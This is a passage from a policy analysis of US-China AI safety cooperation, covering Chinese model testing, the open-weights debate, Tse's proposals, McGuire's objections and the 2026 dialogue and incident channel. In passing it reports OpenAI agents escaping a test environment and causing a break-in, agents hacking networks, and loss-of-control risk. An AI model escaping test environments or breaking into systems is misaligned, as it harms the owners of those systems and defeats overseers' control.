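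Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. In 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. CAICT's first results for 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT does not name the models in its published results, so customers cannot use the results to choose a safer product, and a company with a poor score suffers little embarrassment.

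Concordia's own monitoring platform tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the platform's risk indices had risen by 17% to 50%, while those of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed low. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

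The results from May and August are compatible if models gained dangerous abilities faster than developers improved their safeguards. Some of the increase may also come from changes in the tests, because Concordia had just launched the second version of the platform. Either way, the lack of progress on loss of control is a problem for Tse's argument, because he presents loss of control as the danger that leading scientists in China and the West already agree on.

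### How much of the evidence comes from Concordia

Concordia counts the papers, co-wrote the framework, ran the biological and chemical tests in Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report, and operates the risk monitor. It wrote its favourable account of GLM-5.3's release with the company that released the model. It is the only source here for the paper count, the trends in the risk indices and ByteDance's new department.

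Other evidence does not depend on Concordia. CAISI and the British institute ran their own tests. Axios reported Z.ai's delay when it happened, and the scientists' speeches are on record in Chinese. The American scholar Jeffrey Ding separately translates CAICT's work in his newsletter, ChinAI. Some frontier safety research also has no listed link to Concordia. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a set of frontier-risk tests from a Beijing institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

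Concordia has published rising risk indices and drawn attention to CAICT's poor results, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to flatter Chinese developers. That gives some reason to trust it on the rest. The larger worry is that it may select evidence that favours its case, since it decides which papers count as frontier safety and which developments to headline, and it has an interest in showing that the field it helped to build is growing.

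### The dispute over open weights

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Tse and colleagues count outside inspection as a benefit of open weights, as Tse did in 2025, but they also say that nobody can reverse a release.

Open weights let safety researchers study a model's internal workings, let hospitals and other users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Open weights also help defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to investigate a break-in after the guardrails on American models stopped them from helping. OpenAI's agents, which ran on closed models, had caused the break-in after escaping from a test environment.

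Supporters of openness can also argue that the extra danger has been small so far. On a test of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20.

That argument was weaker a month later. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same test, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76% to 78% for the leading American models. The government testers had found almost the same scores as Z.ai for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which is some reason to believe its figure for GLM-5.3. According to Import AI (2026), the British institute had warned that defenders "have a short window to prepare" before such abilities spread without safeguards.

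Critics of open release worry most about what happens after a download, when the developer can no longer see who is using the model, cut off an abuser or make anyone install a fix. Further training can remove safeguards, sometimes by accident, and one skilled team can share a version without them with people who could not have made it themselves. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited GLM-5.3 when he warned that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with free Chinese models, but the concern is not only commercial. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls them a growing threat to US national security.

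Tse and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They recommend stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones because safeguards may not survive release. They would release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to approved users, and would not release a red-zone model. They also favour removing hazardous material from the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had, although users could still supply it later.

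Their framework doesn't list loss of control among the risks that openness makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there. That seems too generous to openness, because if an open model began acting outside human control, its developer could shut down the copies on its own servers but not those on other people's computers.

The Chinese government has so far left most of these decisions to companies. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. It notes that open models also spread Chinese technology and may win China goodwill abroad. Two legal scholars at Tongji University agree that open models do not yet urgently need regulation, but say this could change quickly. According to Concordia AI, they want a permanent centre to assess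 open models, with tiers based on how capable a model is and how far it could spread.

For now, a dangerous open model would stay off the internet only if its developer chose to withhold it. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 gave its partners time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. After that, as the company acknowledged, it could not control how people modified or used the model.

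## Can the two governments cooperate, and have they?

The two governments can cooperate on narrow matters and began doing so in 2026. They held a round of talks on AI risk in September and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Neither has accepted any limit on the models its companies may build, and nobody has shown publicly that the channel works.

### The record when Tse wrote

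By August 2025, the two governments had held one official meeting on AI and issued one joint statement. They had agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks, and their delegations met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's technical agencies also took part in supporting roles, namely the science ministry, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the CAC. Geopolitechs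 thinks Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI risk.

In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks began, still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel disappeared when the Trump administration took office, which Asia Society blames mainly on how it was staffed.

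China had done somewhat better in wider forums. It attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Henshall (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, considered this significant but thought cooperation with the United States remained an open question. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia joined the writing team of the international scientific report on advanced AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She and Tse discussed this with the Carnegie Council. But governments initially left China out of their international network of AI safety institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). China's role in the network's joint testing was uncertain.

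Tse was right that official talks had lapsed. But simply reviving the Geneva format would have achieved little, because the two sides had not agreed on what to discuss.

### How the proposals would work

Tse wants regular talks, links between the bodies that write standards, shared evaluation of models, and notice of serious incidents, as well as the red lines he described to The Cognitive Revolution.

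**Regular talks** would give each government a fixed occasion to explain what it tests for and why. Carnegie researcher Sheehan argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume there are none and race harder. An American official cannot take a Chinese counterpart's word that Beijing is testing for a given danger, but a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. Sheehan says the talks should build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks and do not require confidence in its intentions.

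**Links between standards bodies** would let TC260 and its American counterparts compare definitions and test methods. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has proposed a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, which would help foreigners work out whether a Chinese document about anquan concerns rogue models or banned content. Daniel Castro, an American technology policy analyst, argues in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) that the two countries can do this kind of technical work without shared laws or matching regulations. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept being brought into compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

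**Shared evaluation** could start with methods. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests comparing how each country organises red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the problem before release. He would not let either side explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist biological knowledge it feeds into them. Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. But nobody can measure these percentages so precisely, and governments would probably be least willing to share the tests that reveal most about biological weapons.

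**Incident notice** is meant to keep governments from mistaking accidents for attacks. For example, an AI agent made in one country might accidentally break into the other's power grid. A Tsinghua CISS paper warns that mistrustful governments could easily misread such cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. A direct channel would let the first country's government quickly explain what had gone wrong. Xiao also wants the two countries to rehearse through joint or parallel exercises before a real emergency.

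The case for doing all this without trust rests on self-interest. Neither government wants a terrorist to use the other's models to make a pathogen, and each is safer if the other's engineers know how to prevent it. Castro compares this with American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety during the Cold War. The argument is strongest for accidents and misuse by private groups, and much weaker for abilities that both states want, such as hacking. Warning each other about incidents is also risky, because an honest warning reveals a weakness to a rival and a government could use a false one to disguise an attack.

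### McGuire's objection

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, led US policy on AI talks with China at the National Security Council under Biden. Shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would not negotiate about AI safety in good faith.

He first cites the Geneva talks, where he says American experts set out the gravest shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about export controls on chips. He infers that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to obtain American technology. He estimates that China was about eight months behind, and he thinks its government worried more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models.

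He then turns to arms control, on which he was also the State Department's lead expert for Russia. China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, and he says it has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make. Leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army see arms control as a "struggle" in which the strongest countries try to keep their lead, and they have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet decline. McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the same way, and he adds that nobody could verify such a limit.

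In his view, Chinese leaders also have no memory of a near-disaster. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests nine months after it.

McGuire sees three ways to change China's calculations. The United States could relax its chip controls and hope for the best, wait for an AI disaster, or widen its lead. He favours widening the lead. He thinks Washington could stretch it to 18–24 months by closing the loopholes in its export controls, because Chinese firms depend heavily on American computing power. Beijing might then accept limits on its own AI in exchange for even modest limits on America's, and would be afraid to cheat. He would still allow a dialogue, as long as the pressure continued and the talks covered only safety.

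### Why others favour narrow talks now

Singer accepts McGuire's account of Geneva but thinks China has changed since. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Chinese experts also have more to say about specific dangers, and Concordia collected their proposals in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and wants work on particular risks that both countries clearly share. Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and turn it into detailed procedures. According to a Tsinghua CISS text, a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two sides need red lines that both can accept.

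These scholars do not speak for the government, and they give up little by publishing such proposals. Still, their proposals counter the claim that nobody on the Chinese side wants to discuss anything except chips.

The verification objection is serious for Tse's red lines but matters much less for the rest of his plan. A government can learn from another's test methods without checking whether the other government applies them, and an incident channel can be useful even between countries with no agreement on AI. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus for this reason. He also concedes that modest exchanges might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

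McGuire's claim that only a wider lead can change Beijing's mind is harder to assess. His own account of the history gives it limited support, because he attributes the 1963 agreements to fear after the missile crisis. Pressure could also confirm Chinese suspicions. A commentator surnamed Chen told Asia Times that Washington would never compromise on technology or export controls and wanted "maximum political gain at minimum cost". Officials who believe that have little reason to think American safety concerns are sincere, however wide the lead.

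The American authors hold similar positions on chips. Singer rejects any trade of "chips for safety", and Sheehan says the United States should walk away if that trade is all China wants. McGuire would keep export controls off the agenda. They disagree about whether talks can achieve anything before the American lead grows.

Poor organisation may be as big an obstacle as lack of motive. The Geneva channel did not survive a change of president, and China's foreign ministry led its delegation, with technical agencies only in supporting roles. A lasting dialogue needs permanent offices on both sides, staffed by people who understand models and have the authority to speak about them. Brookings adds that the governments would have to settle questions such as who attends, how to treat open models, and whether China gets access to American models.

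### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Chinese experts had been asking for official talks to resume since at least January 2026, when Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for this at Davos. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI between their governments.

The two sides described the purpose of the talks differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". Before the summit, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a broader agenda. Trump mentioned "possibly working together for guardrails", according to ORF Middle East's *Chips without architecture*, and Bessent said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi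 Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* concluded that the summit had touched only lightly on AI.

Bessent predicted that the talks would start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams had discussed AI alongside their trade consultations. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this their first AI dialogue and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time.

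Xi arrived in Washington two days later. At the White House, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

On 25 September the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its AI passage alongside the Chinese State Council's version. Both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would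 take place "by November 2026". The State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it.

The next meeting would take place in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use it to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

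Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. China evidently did not make relief on chips a condition for talking, as McGuire's account of its motives might have suggested it would. But the US did combine pressure with limited talks, much as he had recommended.

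The military understanding could be the most important result of the year, but its terms are vague. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would allow AI to act autonomously in smaller operations. McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons would probably remain the only military area where the two countries would give up advantages from AI. If both militaries followed the broader version, he would be wrong, although they could still use AI with a human in charge.

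### The November meeting and the incident channel

The leaders met in Shenzhen, but published accounts of the trip do not appear to mention a separate session of the AI dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or counted the leaders' discussion as the promised exchange. No report confirms that the specialists' meeting due by November took place.

The incident channel is just as uncertain. Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of its models. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be, or what would happen after an alert. An official who discovers that a model has escaped a test environment needs to know whether the incident is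 serious enough to report and whom to call. The two governments have agreed to build a channel, but they cannot rely on it until they answer these questions.

The AI dialogue is also still tied to the rest of U.S.–China relations. Treasury Secretary Bessent has been its main American spokesman, and the September talks took place alongside trade negotiations. This link has given the dialogue access to senior officials and regular summits, with another Trump–Xi meeting planned for mid-December in Miami. But a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt the discussion of pathogens.

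### Neither government will slow down

Incidents in which AI systems hacked computer networks led US companies, employees and politicians to discuss slowing development or building ways to shut down powerful systems. China's government generally sees AI as manageable and its benefits as greater than its risks, according to Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, which summarises New York Times reporting.

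Beijing has some reason to suspect that American calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back, because a freeze on both sides would preserve the American lead. A country that is catching up therefore has reason to refuse one. Chen goes further and says Washington wants global AI rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. The American government worries that a slowdown observed only by American companies would help China catch up. A joint slowdown would have to overcome both fears, and each country would need to know that the other had stopped.

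Trump is no more willing than Xi to accept limits on AI. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Xi's public language is closer than Trump's to Tse's, but Xi has not offered to limit Chinese models either.

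Most of Tse's proposals can go ahead despite this refusal, because exchanging test methods or reporting accidents need not delay anyone's next model. But his red lines require the commitment both governments have avoided, because a rule against models that improve themselves beyond human control would have to stop a developer at some point.

### What became of each proposal

| Proposal | Score | Position in early December 2026 |
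|---|---|---|
| Regular government talks | Adopted, but not yet regular | One round in September; no report of a separate November session |
| Notice of incidents | Announced | Both governments agreed to a channel; nothing public shows that it operates |
| Shared evaluation | Announced in part | Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices; no joint tests |
| Links between standards bodies | Untouched | No announced arrangement between TC260 and American bodies |
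| Red lines for models | Untouched | Understandings on nuclear and military decisions, but no limit on what models may be able to do |

The last score is low despite the agreements on human control of weapons, because Tse's red lines concern what AI models can do, whoever uses them, while those agreements restrict how armed forces use AI.

Nothing connects these steps to the op-ed. McGuire says China had long sought a dialogue, and Tse's proposals overlap with those of many other experts in both countries. Washington more likely changed its position because new AI models could find security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Just before the Beijing summit, Singer noted that Bessent had already warned that AI could help attackers strike American banks at scale.
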